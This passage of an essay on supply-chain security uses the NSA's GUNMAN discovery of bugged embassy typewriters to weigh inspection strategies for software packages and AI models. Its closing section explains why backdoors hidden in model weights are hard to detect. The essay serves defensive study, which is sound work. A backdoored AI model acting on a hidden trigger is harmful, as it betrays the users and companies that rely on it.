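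President Reagan approved the NSA's plan in February 1984. Staff had 100 days to replace the embassy's electronic equipment, and they told nearly everyone there that it was a communications upgrade. Before shipping the new equipment, they took it apart and X-rayed it to create a record that would help them detect any later changes. They sealed it in bags that the Soviets couldn't copy and used staples with microscopic markings, so that any tampering on the journey would show.

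About 11 tons of old equipment went back to the NSA's headquarters in Maryland, where some 25 people inspected it item by item, starting with the cipher machines and eventually reaching the typewriters. On 23 July, a technician noticed an extra coil on a power switch, X-rayed the whole typewriter and found the device in the metal bar. The NSA found this first device in American equipment 18 months after the French discovery, and for seven of those months it didn't know about the French device.

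The embassy needed 250 replacement typewriters, but the NSA could get only 50, which it put in the most sensitive areas. Of the 44 typewriters it brought back, six contained devices. Once a slow laboratory search had shown NSA staff what to look for, they trained other inspectors, who found the other 10 of the 16 devices in ordinary field inspections, seven in Moscow and three in Leningrad.

This suggests that a few very thorough inspections can be more useful than many shallow ones. If the embassy had 250 typewriters and 13 contained devices, fully X-raying 40 chosen at random would have had about a 90% chance of finding at least one device. The same approach works badly when tampering is rare. Düzgün's scan of GGUF repositories on Hugging Face found one malicious repository in 45,000. At that rate, a company would have to examine over 100,000 repositories for the same chance of finding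 one. Thorough inspection makes more sense for the few models and packages a company relies on most, especially if a capable attacker has targeted that company.

After finding the devices, the Americans still didn't know what they had lost. The FBI tried to establish where in each building the typewriters had been and who had used them, but the State Department routinely destroyed such records after two years. Companies that delete their logs early have the same problem. Adding dates to an inventory of models and packages takes little effort and would at least show what an attacker could have reached.

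The seals and special packaging also depended on people using them properly. In spring 1984, an NSA chemist visited a US Navy ship and asked how the crew stored the keys for its encryption equipment. The man in charge had taken all the keys out of their tamper-proof canister at once, instead of only the one he needed that day. He also praised the plastic bags the canisters came in, which he found great for storing fish bait. Similarly, a signature on a software package gives no protection if the company's installer never checks it.

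### What the typewriters had that software may not

The GUNMAN search worked partly because the NSA knew what an untampered typewriter looked like. For ordinary software, checksums and independent rebuilds make this comparison easier. Software is also much easier to replace than 11 tons of equipment, as long as a trustworthy version exists.

But attackers can also reach more victims. The Soviets needed physical access to each typewriter, so in eight years they tampered with only 16 that the Americans know of. An attacker who gets into a supplier's build system can reach every customer with one update.

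The comparison is weakest for the weights of an AI model. An extra coil is out of place in a typewriter, but a backdoor in a model is made of the same kind of numbers as the rest of the weights. The buyer also usually has no untampered version to compare with the supplier's. Training one independently would be expensive, and a difference wouldn't prove tampering, because honest training runs also produce different weights.
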